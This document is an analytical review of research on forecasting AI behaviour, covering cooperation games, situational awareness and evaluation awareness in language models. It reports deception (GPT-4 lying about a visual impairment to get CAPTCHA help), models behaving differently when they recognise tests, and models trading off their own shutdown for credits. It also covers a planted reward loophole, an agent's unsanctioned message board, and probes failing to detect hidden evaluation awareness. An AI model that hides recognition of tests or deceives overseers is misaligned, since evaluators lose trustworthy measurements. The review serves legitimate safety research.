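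Varying the reasoning effort of a single model is a better test, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did this with o3-mini. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, in which the agents gave at least 15 tokens in 66 per cent of decisions and at most 5 in 30 per cent, so the extra effort seems to have made play more extreme as well as more generous.

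Affonso reports two similar comparisons with many more trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated somewhat more than its V3, at 36.6 against 31.0 per cent, but those are separate models. Thinking raised strategic depth in all three pairs. Since the standard versions also wrote some visible text before choosing, these results compare more reasoning with less, and don't show what happens when a model has to answer immediately. Kumar and colleagues likewise found no effect from asking for step-by-step reasoning in their six games. Reasoning can still matter in particular conditions, as it did for Llama 3.3 70B with a long memory in *The Memory Curse*.

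The comparison by de Melo and colleagues can't show whether built-in reasoning changes how much models cooperate. Claude's average cooperation rate was 56.8 per cent before built-in reasoning and 56.7 per cent after, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose. The researchers point out that training data, size and safety training changed at the same time. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but left this request out of the older models' main runs because explaining can change behaviour.

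### A capacity game that is not about cooperation

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), agents told to maximise their own payoff decided in each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. With four agents and a capacity of two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Agents that tossed a coin would overload it in 31.25 per cent. The experiment does not measure whether smarter models behave worse, although its results seem to show that they do.

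This is the El Farol game again. An agent wins a point by requesting when there is room or by staying out when there isn't, and otherwise loses one. Coin-tossing is not what payoff-maximising players would do. Suppose all four request with the same probability p. Requesting wins if at most one of the other three requests, and staying out wins if all three do. Neither choice is better when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

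which gives p ≈ 0.65. An overload needs at least three requests, and at this value it happens in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to a self-interested equilibrium, and only the larger models' result needs a special explanation. Mori and Johnson suggest that models which reason alike end up acting alike.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, or even of model size. The larger models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, so the two groups also differed in model generation. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they may have assigned the agents different personalities and added randomness differently from run to run.

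The studies differ in their games, models and instructions, and most of the apparent disagreement comes from treating them as if they tested the same thing. The comparisons that change little besides reasoning don't support a general claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Something about how OpenAI built its early reasoning models may still have made them less cooperative.

### Three routes to different behaviour

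A more capable model may behave differently because it understands the game better. De Melo and colleagues tested this with the harmony game, in which a player always earns more by cooperating: 8 points instead of 7 if the other player cooperates, and 7 instead of 3 if it defects. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were matching an uncooperative counterpart. The newer models always cooperated, and when their thinking was turned down to the minimum, they defected only once in over a thousand decisions.

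Better understanding raised cooperation here because the harmony game rewards cooperation. In the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a model with the same understanding would recognize that defecting earns more. Even a forecaster who knows the payoffs therefore can't predict whether the next generation will cooperate more just from knowing that it will understand games better, because the model may have goals besides earning points.

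Which outcomes a model pursues depends on training, the second route. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both played the harmony game perfectly, so both can presumably work out that 7 points are better than 5 in the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With generous counterparts, one always chose the 5 and the other always chose the 7. A difference in what their developers trained them to do explains this more easily than a difference in understanding.

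In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that instruction tuning affected cooperation more than model size did within one family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The study compared models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which Alibaba had trained further. In a ten-round public goods game, tuning raised both opening and later contributions. Greater size had no clear effect on opening contributions and lowered later ones, but by less than half as much as tuning raised them.

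The third route is that new actions become available, either because the developer adds tools or because the model can find options that earlier ones missed. This can't show up in Affonso's games, because every model chooses from the same fixed list. The game with sanctions gives a hint of how much new actions could matter. Llama 3.3 70B joined the group with sanctions almost every time, but o1-mini joined it 28 per cent of the time. People in the original human experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while all the language models did the reverse. A model's record in a game without sanctions would not have shown either fact, or whether the model would set up its own message board, as one of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

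### Whether capabilities are easier to extrapolate than propensities

These results suggest the hypothesis that a model's capabilities are easier to forecast from its predecessors than its tendencies are. A plausible reason is that developers all want their models to reason well, so each generation should improve on the last, but they have no shared target for how often a model should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The harmony game results fit this explanation, as does the finding that thinking raised strategic depth in all three of Affonso's pairs while cooperation moved in different directions.

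The similar coordination and depth scores are weaker support than they seem. If all models score about the same on a measure, predicting no change will give a good forecast, whether the measure concerns a capability or a propensity. Some propensities are just as uniform. In Affonso's data, 20 of the 25 models cooperated less than 10 per cent of the time immediately after an opponent's defection. This doesn't show that later models are as unforgiving as GPT-4, which failed to resume cooperation once its opponent did. A tit-for-tat player would resume cooperation at that point, but it also never cooperates immediately after a defection.

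Trends in capabilities can also fail to continue in larger models. In Teo's other game, players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins, so lower guesses usually indicate deeper reasoning. Guesses mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model's guess rose to 44.4, well above what the trend would have predicted. Because 44.4 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, the model may have taken two steps of reasoning from 100 instead of starting from 50, the usual assumption for human players.

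Teo also found no last-round defection at any model size, even when the prompt pointed out that the round was the last. A forecaster extrapolating from these models would have expected larger ones to cooperate to the end, but GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. It is unclear whether this counts against extrapolating capabilities or extrapolating propensities, because last-round cooperation doesn't show whether a model missed the advantage of defecting or saw it and declined.

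A fair test would measure a model's answers and its moves separately. Before the last round, researchers could ask the model which move earns more points, and then let it play. With at least three generations from several developers, they could use the earlier models to forecast the newest model's answers and moves, then compare the errors. Affonso has published the full dataset, so anyone could already repeat the straight-line forecasts above for coordination and strategic depth. That would compare two kinds of score on the same models, but it could not show whether a change came from size, training or opponents.

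## Situational awareness and what could be foreseen from GPT-3

To forecast a property of future models, researchers must first think to measure it. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, there was no established test of whether a language model could identify itself as one or tell an evaluation from real use. Both abilities are part of what is now called situational awareness, and they matter because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. GPT-3 is therefore a useful historical case for judging inferences from today's models to more capable ones, because we can ask how much of the later development an observer could have predicted from what was measurable in 2020.

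### The parts of situational awareness

A situationally aware model knows facts about itself, infers its circumstances, and acts on both. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. A purchasing agent might correctly state that it is a language model but fail to notice that its "supplier" is a researcher's script. Another might notice the script but not change its behavior.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe situational awareness as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to oneself and one's context, and using it to choose actions. For example, a model with this skill might know what behaviour its supervisors are looking for and which interface it is using. The skill comes in degrees and researchers can test it through behaviour, so calling a model situationally aware does not imply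 that it is conscious.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, set a stricter standard for situational awareness. A model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, and must be able to recognise which stage it is in. It must also have self-locating knowledge, meaning it knows these facts apply to itself. They give the example of an actor with amnesia who reads about himself in a newspaper. He learns that the actor needs daily medication, but he won't look for it until he suspects that he is that actor. Likewise, a model could explain how evaluators test language models without using that knowledge to pass a test.

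### What GPT-3 was in 2020

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and named the largest GPT-3. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and its only task was to predict the next one. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to follow instructions or act as an assistant.

This made it hard to question GPT-3 about itself. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening of a news article, it often continued the text as a tweet, adding replies and follow-up tweets. They had to put three complete articles in the prompt before it reliably wrote a fourth. If someone had asked GPT-3 whether it was a language model, it might have continued the question as part of a short story or an interview with a person, so its answer would have been weak evidence of what it knew about itself.

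GPT-3 also had little opportunity to learn about itself by reading. Most of its training text came from web pages collected between 2016 and 2019. Those pages could have discussed GPT-2, which came out in 2019, but not GPT-3, which did not exist yet.

The prediction error of the GPT-3 models fell smoothly as OpenAI used more computation, continuing an earlier trend for another two orders of magnitude. Scores on trivia questions also rose smoothly with model size. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and none of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word. An observer in 2020 could reasonably have predicted from the trivia results that larger models would know more facts, including facts about machine learning, but those results provided no basis for predicting whether a model would apply such facts to itself.

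Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had seen its test questions in training, which could have inflated its scores through memorised answers. They found 132 problems from the Winograd schemas benchmark in the training text. For a quarter of the benchmarks, their deliberately cautious method flagged more than half of the examples as possible overlaps. They concluded that the effect on scores was mostly negligible. The same overlap could help a model recognise that it is taking a test, but they did not examine this.

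### From a concept to a test

Ajeya Cotra introduced the term "situational awareness" to AI safety in 2022, in an essay on how AI systems might take over, and Ngo and colleagues developed the idea the same year. Ethan Perez and colleagues wrote some early tests that asked models about their own architecture and training. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls the early evidence inconclusive and notes that the models Perez and colleagues tested lacked at least some basic facts about themselves. In a later revision of their paper, Ngo and colleagues report that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85 per cent of the same questions correctly.

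That is a large improvement, but it mainly concerns facts about the model itself. GPT-4 also differed from the earlier models in much more than size. Berglund and colleagues point out that later training on human feedback rewards a model for accurate statements about itself. A high score may therefore partly reflect answers that GPT-4 was trained to give.

Other early evidence is anecdotal. When a user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address, it invented code that called a large language model. An early GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told a person that it needed help with a CAPTCHA because of a visual impairment. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples come from prompts that encouraged the model to think about itself. They are more concerned about a model that does so reliably without prompting.

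Anecdotes about a chatbot's behavior can easily mislead readers about its situational awareness. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models*, a forum post, discusses a case in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, refused to translate a text after a web search showed that the text was about Sydney. The post argues that this took little awareness, because Sydney's prompt or training probably already contained its name, so it only had to connect the name with the text and continue as an offended person would.

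In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues moved beyond anecdotes with the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of over 13,000 questions. They tested 16 models on it. Chat models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants, scored higher than the base models they were built from. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores, so extrapolating from GPT-3's trivia results would have missed part of what SAD measures.

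### Out-of-context reasoning

Berglund and colleagues wanted to forecast situational awareness before it became strong, so they looked for a component of it that they could measure in weaker models. They chose out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses something it learned in training that the prompt doesn't mention. A model would need this ability to recognise a safety test it had read about in a paper and recall how to pass it.

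Researchers invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. One called Pangolin, for example, answers in German. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of these seven doing their tasks, and then asked each model to respond as a particular chatbot. To succeed as Pangolin, a model had to answer an English question in German with no instruction to do so.

The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6 per cent when fine-tuned on a single description of each chatbot, repeated many times, compared with 2 per cent before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. Accuracy rose to 17 per cent when they used 300 paraphrases of each description, and rose further when they added examples of three other chatbots performing other tasks. The table shows results with both the paraphrases and the examples for the four GPT-3 models, from smallest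 to largest, including results for three of the seven tasks.

| Model | Average of seven tasks | Repeat a fixed phrase | Give a country's calling code | Give an antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| babbage | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| curie | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| davinci | 37% | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but scores on individual tasks do not. Someone who tested only the two smallest models would have seen no success on calling codes or antonyms. Even davinci never answered in German under this prompt. Part of the improvement comes from larger models being better at the tasks themselves, since small models do worse even when the prompt includes the instructions.

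Berglund and colleagues report that accuracy also improved with size in Meta's LLaMA-1 models, but they tested only two sizes. With the prompt used for the table, the smaller model averaged about 22 per cent over the seven tasks and the larger about 23 per cent. The evidence that accuracy rises with size therefore comes mostly from GPT-3.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents. The best model scored 9 per cent. Another experiment tested whether models can resolve conflicts between descriptions, which matters because the internet contains many false claims about AI. When one of two invented news sources was right 75 per cent of the time, GPT-3 gave that source's answer 92 per cent of the time.

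Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small LLaMA model to write film reviews, rewarding it with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 training steps, a model that had read about Pangolin wrote in German 88 per cent of the time. A control model that had read everything except the Pangolin descriptions never discovered the bonus. A fact from earlier training thus determined which loophole the model found, though the researchers had planted both the fact and the loophole.

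The GPT-3 models in these experiments were base models from the original family. OpenAI's later davinci-002 is a different model despite its name, so its scores can't be used in place of scores from GPT-3 in 2020. Berglund and colleagues think that base models at GPT-3's level have at best weak situational awareness and do not know that they are language models.

### Four meanings of "hard to predict"

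The claim that situational awareness was hard to predict from GPT-3 could mean that nobody had the concept, that nobody had a test for it, that the trend with model size was irregular, or that later training changed the system. These explanations have different implications for forecasting, and some have better evidence than others.

The general idea of situational awareness was older than GPT-3. Ngo and colleagues cite digital organisms from 2001 that evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop an unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Such a model would need to know something about its situation. In 2020, researchers lacked a separate name for this knowledge and a definition they could apply to language models.

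A better explanation is that no one had thought of the test. Fine-tuning GPT-3 was already possible in 2020, and nothing in the chatbot experiment required a more advanced model. Berglund and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the paraphrases, but people could have written them. OpenAI could therefore have measured out-of-context reasoning in GPT-3 about three years earlier.

Later training also mattered a great deal. A text predictor can continue a document written by anyone, while an assistant answers as one particular character, which its developer usually trains to describe itself accurately. The forum post *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* therefore recommends assessing the fine-tuned models that companies deploy, and says situational awareness is unlikely to arise from text prediction alone. Berglund and colleagues disagree, and find it plausible that a base model's knowledge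 of the world would eventually include what kind of model it is and who made it. If the forum post is right, even a perfect forecast of how base models change as they get larger would have missed most of the change in situational awareness.

There is a good case that the development could nonetheless have been foreseen in broad terms. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. They suggested learning objectives from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which is roughly what developers later did. An observer could also have predicted that later models would be trained on text about GPT-3, and that an assistant would need an answer when a user asked what it was.

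This reasoning is enough to predict the direction of the change without any new test, but not when it would come, how strong it would be, or whether models would use the knowledge unprompted. It also benefits from hindsight, because Brown and colleagues listed several other promising approaches, including training on images and a different network design, and an observer would have had to pick the ones that mattered.

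### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Researchers debate whether trends with model size, including this one, are regular enough to extrapolate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would fail too.

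Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Each token correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
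| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

A researcher who scores only whole answers would see almost no progress at first and then rapid improvement, even though accuracy per token rises by just 15 points. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended this explanation to models that always output the token they rank first. Across 24 models, the share of cases in which the right token ranked first rose smoothly with model size. Requiring more consecutive tokens to be right made the resulting curve steeper.

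Situational awareness could also appear suddenly for this reason, since it requires several abilities at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model must recall the relevant fact, recognise its circumstances and act on both, and that its chance of doing each rises from 30 to 90 per cent. If the three are independent, its chance of doing all three rises from 3 to 73 per cent. Measuring each ability separately would give earlier warning, which is why Berglund and colleagues looked for a component ability that varies smoothly.

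Scoring does not explain every jump, however. Wei and colleagues note that some abilities also emerge on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and scoring cannot hide partly correct answers. They found that models' probability of giving the right answer often improved before their scores did, but they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by prediction error instead of size. On certain tasks, performance improved only once the error fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring.

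*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) is more optimistic. It points out that a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump when researchers have only five models spread over many orders of magnitude. With more models, performance on four supposedly emergent tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves. The study could often forecast where performance would rise sharply using only models that scored slightly above chance. It also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks. Still, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes emergent abilities as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

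Explanations of a failure can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might have done badly at comparing word meanings because it reads text in only one direction. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance. Anyone who accepted the explanation would have expected models of this design to keep failing.

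All these forecasts concern tasks for which researchers already had questions and correct answers. In 2020, nobody had written questions to test situational awareness, so better scoring would not have helped to forecast it.

### Whether evaluation awareness grows predictably

Researchers now have tests for evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that involves telling a test from real use, so they can check how well it extrapolates. Most of these tests report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If a detector scores each prompt by how test-like it seems, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three test prompts score 9, 6 and 4 and two real ones score 5 and 2, the test prompt scores higher in five of the six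 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) used a linear probe as the detector. While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for test prompts and for prompts imitating real use, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored 400 SAD prompts by how far each lay in that direction. They report that the result follows a power law in model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, which would allow forecasts for larger models.

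The evidence for this law is thin. The paper names only ten models in the four families it analyses. Five are Gemma 3 models, and no other family has more than two. The researchers excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, citing anomalous patterns and earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that Qwen does not follow the trend. They also used each model's best-scoring layer, and larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck. For one model, changing the conversation template substantially changed the result.

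Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied a similar probe to the same part of SAD, with more model sizes per family. Manek also asked each model whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment, a question that random guessing would get right half the time.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
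|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |

With 400 prompts, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.03, so some of Qwen's ups and downs could be noise. Gemma's decline is too large to be noise. Manek tested an older generation of Gemma than Chaudhary and colleagues did, so both measurements could be right. Together, they rule out a single law that holds for every model family.

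Gemma's decline was nonetheless regular. A line through the scores of the two smaller models, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts 0.590 for the largest, which scored 0.586. The same method predicts 0.79 for Qwen's 7-billion model from the 1.5- and 3-billion models, but it scored 0.69. A forecaster using this method would have been very accurate for Gemma and inaccurate for Qwen, and would not have known in advance which forecast to trust.

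The two measures also give different results. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model has the highest probe score in its family but did slightly worse than guessing when asked. The probe shows that the model contains information about the distinction, but not that the model uses it.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models from seven families each classify 500 conversations as tests or real use. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to AUROC, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. At that rate, tuning raised AUROC as much as making a model 5 to 270 times larger would, though the upper figure is well beyond the range of sizes tested. Letting a model reason at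 length before answering made no reliable difference.

Gemma 2's 27-billion-parameter model was among the best in this study but close to chance in Manek's. The classification task used whole conversations in one study and single prompts in the other, and this difference seems to matter more than any general ability to recognise tests. Nayan and colleagues found the same within their own study, where only one of 15 correlations between measures of evaluation awareness was statistically significant.

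Some of the models were probably recognising the format of a prompt rather than whether it was a test. Nayan and colleagues used a set of prompts in which both tests and real requests could look like benchmark questions or casual chat. The score of the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and the best model reached only 0.622. Several models labelled almost every prompt that looked like a benchmark question as a test, even when it was a real request. Training a model on more exam-style questions might therefore raise its score without improving its understanding of its circumstances.

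Evaluation awareness can also change while a model's size stays fixed. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate at which a model referred to being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent within a single OpenAI training run. A forecast based on size would have predicted no change, since the number of parameters stayed the same. The rate counts only what the model wrote, so it may miss cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

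### Social behaviour that nobody measures yet

Current multi-agent research may be missing some social propensity, just as researchers in 2020 missed situational awareness. The message board in the July 2026 incident is a plausible example because, although researchers already knew about collusion, they could not have found this form of it in the games described earlier.

Researchers could follow Berglund and colleagues and break such behaviour into parts that can be tested separately. To organise others through a message board, an agent has to notice that other agents exist, find somewhere to leave a message that they can read, and expect some of them to respond. Each of these abilities may improve visibly long before any agent has all three. The studies of evaluation awareness suggest running such tests at several points during training as well as across model sizes, analysing each model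 family separately, and presenting the same situation in more than one format. When researchers think of a new property, they can also test older models for it, if developers have kept them available, to see whether a trend was already under way.

Testing each part of the behaviour can show when the behaviour has become possible, but an agent that passes all three tests may never set up a message board.

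## When a model recognises that it is being tested

A model that recognises a textbook game, or recognises that it is in an experiment, may repeat an answer from its training data or give the one the experimenter seems to want. It may then behave differently in a purchasing job that it doesn't recognise as either. If so, results from simple games would not be a reliable guide to behaviour in complex environments, or to the behaviour of more capable models if those models recognise games and experiments more often.

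Suppose, with invented numbers, that two generations of a model both cooperate 80 per cent of the time when they think they are being tested and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. The older model recognises 20 per cent of experimental games as tests, so it cooperates in 48 per cent of the games. The newer one recognises 90 per cent and cooperates in 76 per cent. An experimenter would report a large rise in cooperation, although both models would cooperate 40 per cent of the time in deployment.

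In Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, z would have to include whether the model thinks it is being tested. If the model recognises every game as a test, the experimenter has no data on how often it cooperates when it thinks it is not being tested, which is the case that matters in deployment.

### Knowing the game and doubting the stakes

Recognising a game from training text is different from believing that nothing real is at stake. A purchasing agent could identify a real negotiation as a Prisoner's Dilemma and still treat the money as real. Another model could face an invented scenario that no textbook covers and conclude that the other players don't exist.

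The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise it from the payoffs even when the options are labelled J and F to hide the word "cooperate". *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) examines whether models compute the equilibria of such games or recall them. To rule out recall, it trains models on freshly sampled payoff matrices, which they can't have memorised. The trained models did well on small games hidden in larger matrices if a player could eliminate the extra moves by reasoning, but failed when the extra moves were random.

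Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their tournaments were reasoning. The models faced situations that can't have occurred in earlier tournaments, and their explanations adapted to the opponent. They also played in very different styles, although they had presumably read the same literature. These are good reasons to think that the models weren't replaying memorised matches, but weaker evidence against the idea that each model was applying a memorised general strategy, such as tit-for-tat, to every opponent.

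A model that thinks it is being tested may become less careful because nobody can get hurt, or more careful because its answers are being graded. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests in several framings. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the requests in their original form, 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real, and 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few mid-size models, by 30 percentage points in one case.

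### Agents that pay for their own upkeep

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, studied cooperation in a scenario without a textbook answer. They told each model that it was one of many instances on a platform, where it earned credits by completing tasks and paid 10 credits of upkeep per round. If its balance fell below zero, it would never run again. The model then chose between two packages of work for itself and another model. There were four kinds of choice:

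| What is at stake | Selfish option | Generous option |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | A varying number of credits for itself | 40 credits for the other model |
| Its own survival | 1 credit, just enough to pay its upkeep | It shuts down and the other model gets 10,000 credits |
| The other model's survival | It gets 100 credits and the other model shuts down | 1 credit for the other model, just enough for its upkeep |
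| Tasks | More of the work it prefers | A better mix of work for the other model |

In their prompts, Perrault and Wilder described the other model in seven ways. In three, it was the model's own continuation, a fork of it, or another instance with the same weights (parameters) and a different history. In the other four, it was a model with different weights, described either with no further detail or as having similar goals, similar capabilities, or a habit of spending spare resources on video games.

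In the first of three settings, the baseline, the other model would not learn of the decision. In the public setting, future partners could see it. In the declared evaluation, the prompt began with a paragraph stating that this was a simulated evaluation used in training, and that the model's reward was the credits it accumulated, averaged over many runs.

In the baseline, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as highly as credits for itself, and valued credits for others less. It often gave up its own survival for its continuation but almost never for its fork, although the two descriptions differed only in that word. Perrault and Wilder infer that Sol cares about models it regards as close to itself, since a continuation and a fork are equally useful as partners. But comparing one pair of words can't rule out a simple framing effect.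 When its actions were public, Sol became more generous with credits and tasks but not with survival. In the declared evaluation, it became much less cooperative on nearly every measure.

The open-weight model GLM 5.3 behaved similarly, though it placed some value on the survival of every counterparty. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, cooperated with nearly everyone in the baseline, accepting its own shutdown to help others and refusing to let them shut down. The main exception was the model that played video games, which it was more willing to let shut down. Making actions public changed Fable's behaviour little. In the declared evaluation, Fable valued credits for its continuation or fork above credits for other models, and became more willing to let its copies shut down in exchange for credits.

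The paragraph that announced the evaluation also set a reward rule, so these results don't show that awareness of being tested changes cooperation. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, adding an instruction to maximise points was enough to make three models defect almost always. Sol and GLM may likewise have become more selfish because the reward rule gave them a new goal. Perrault and Wilder didn't need to separate the effects of the announcement and the rule, because they designed this setting to test whether models would cooperate with copies whose behaviour they could predict.

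### How often the models mentioned a test

Perrault and Wilder also drew 400 responses per model, spread evenly across the settings, and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for explicit references to an evaluation, simulation, test or artificial scenario. Sol's own responses contained such a reference in only 4 of 400 cases. The rates for the other two models were:

| Model | Baseline | Public actions | Declared evaluation |
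|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

Each percentage is based on about 133 responses, so GLM's rise from 19 to 27 per cent could be due to chance, but the increases in the last column are too large for chance to explain.

Perrault and Wilder treat these rates as a lower bound on awareness, because they had told every model in the last column that it was in an evaluation, yet most responses did not mention it. They could also read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries of Sol's and Fable's, so Sol's rate is poor evidence that it was less aware than GLM. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) give similar reasons for treating their own counts as a lower bound in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. However, Perrault and Wilder counted a reference even if the model denied being in a test, so their rates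 are a lower bound on how often a model considered the possibility, but not necessarily on how often it believed it was being tested.

A newer model can recognise tests more often than its predecessor but mention them less. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent with Opus 4.6.

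Measurements of a model's internal state can't yet reliably show whether it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared such measurements with stated awareness in six open-weight models, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this recognition in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably detect the recognition from the model's internal activity.

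### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best-known evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising artificial scenarios, including some that were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness, according to Fortune (2025).

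Anthropic notes that this result could occur without strategic deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Even with the representations suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved roughly as well as earlier Claude models, or better.

Suppression may also change behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) altered the neurons most associated with statements about being tested in one open-weight model, QwQ-32B. The model then refused fewer harmful requests, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of such statements explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from a component of the same neurons' output that promotes refusal. If the two functions overlap similarly in Sonnet 4.5, suppression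 could have made it misbehave more without changing whether it recognised the test.

Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, this suspicion would also protect real users, and removing it during testing would make the model look worse than it is in deployment.

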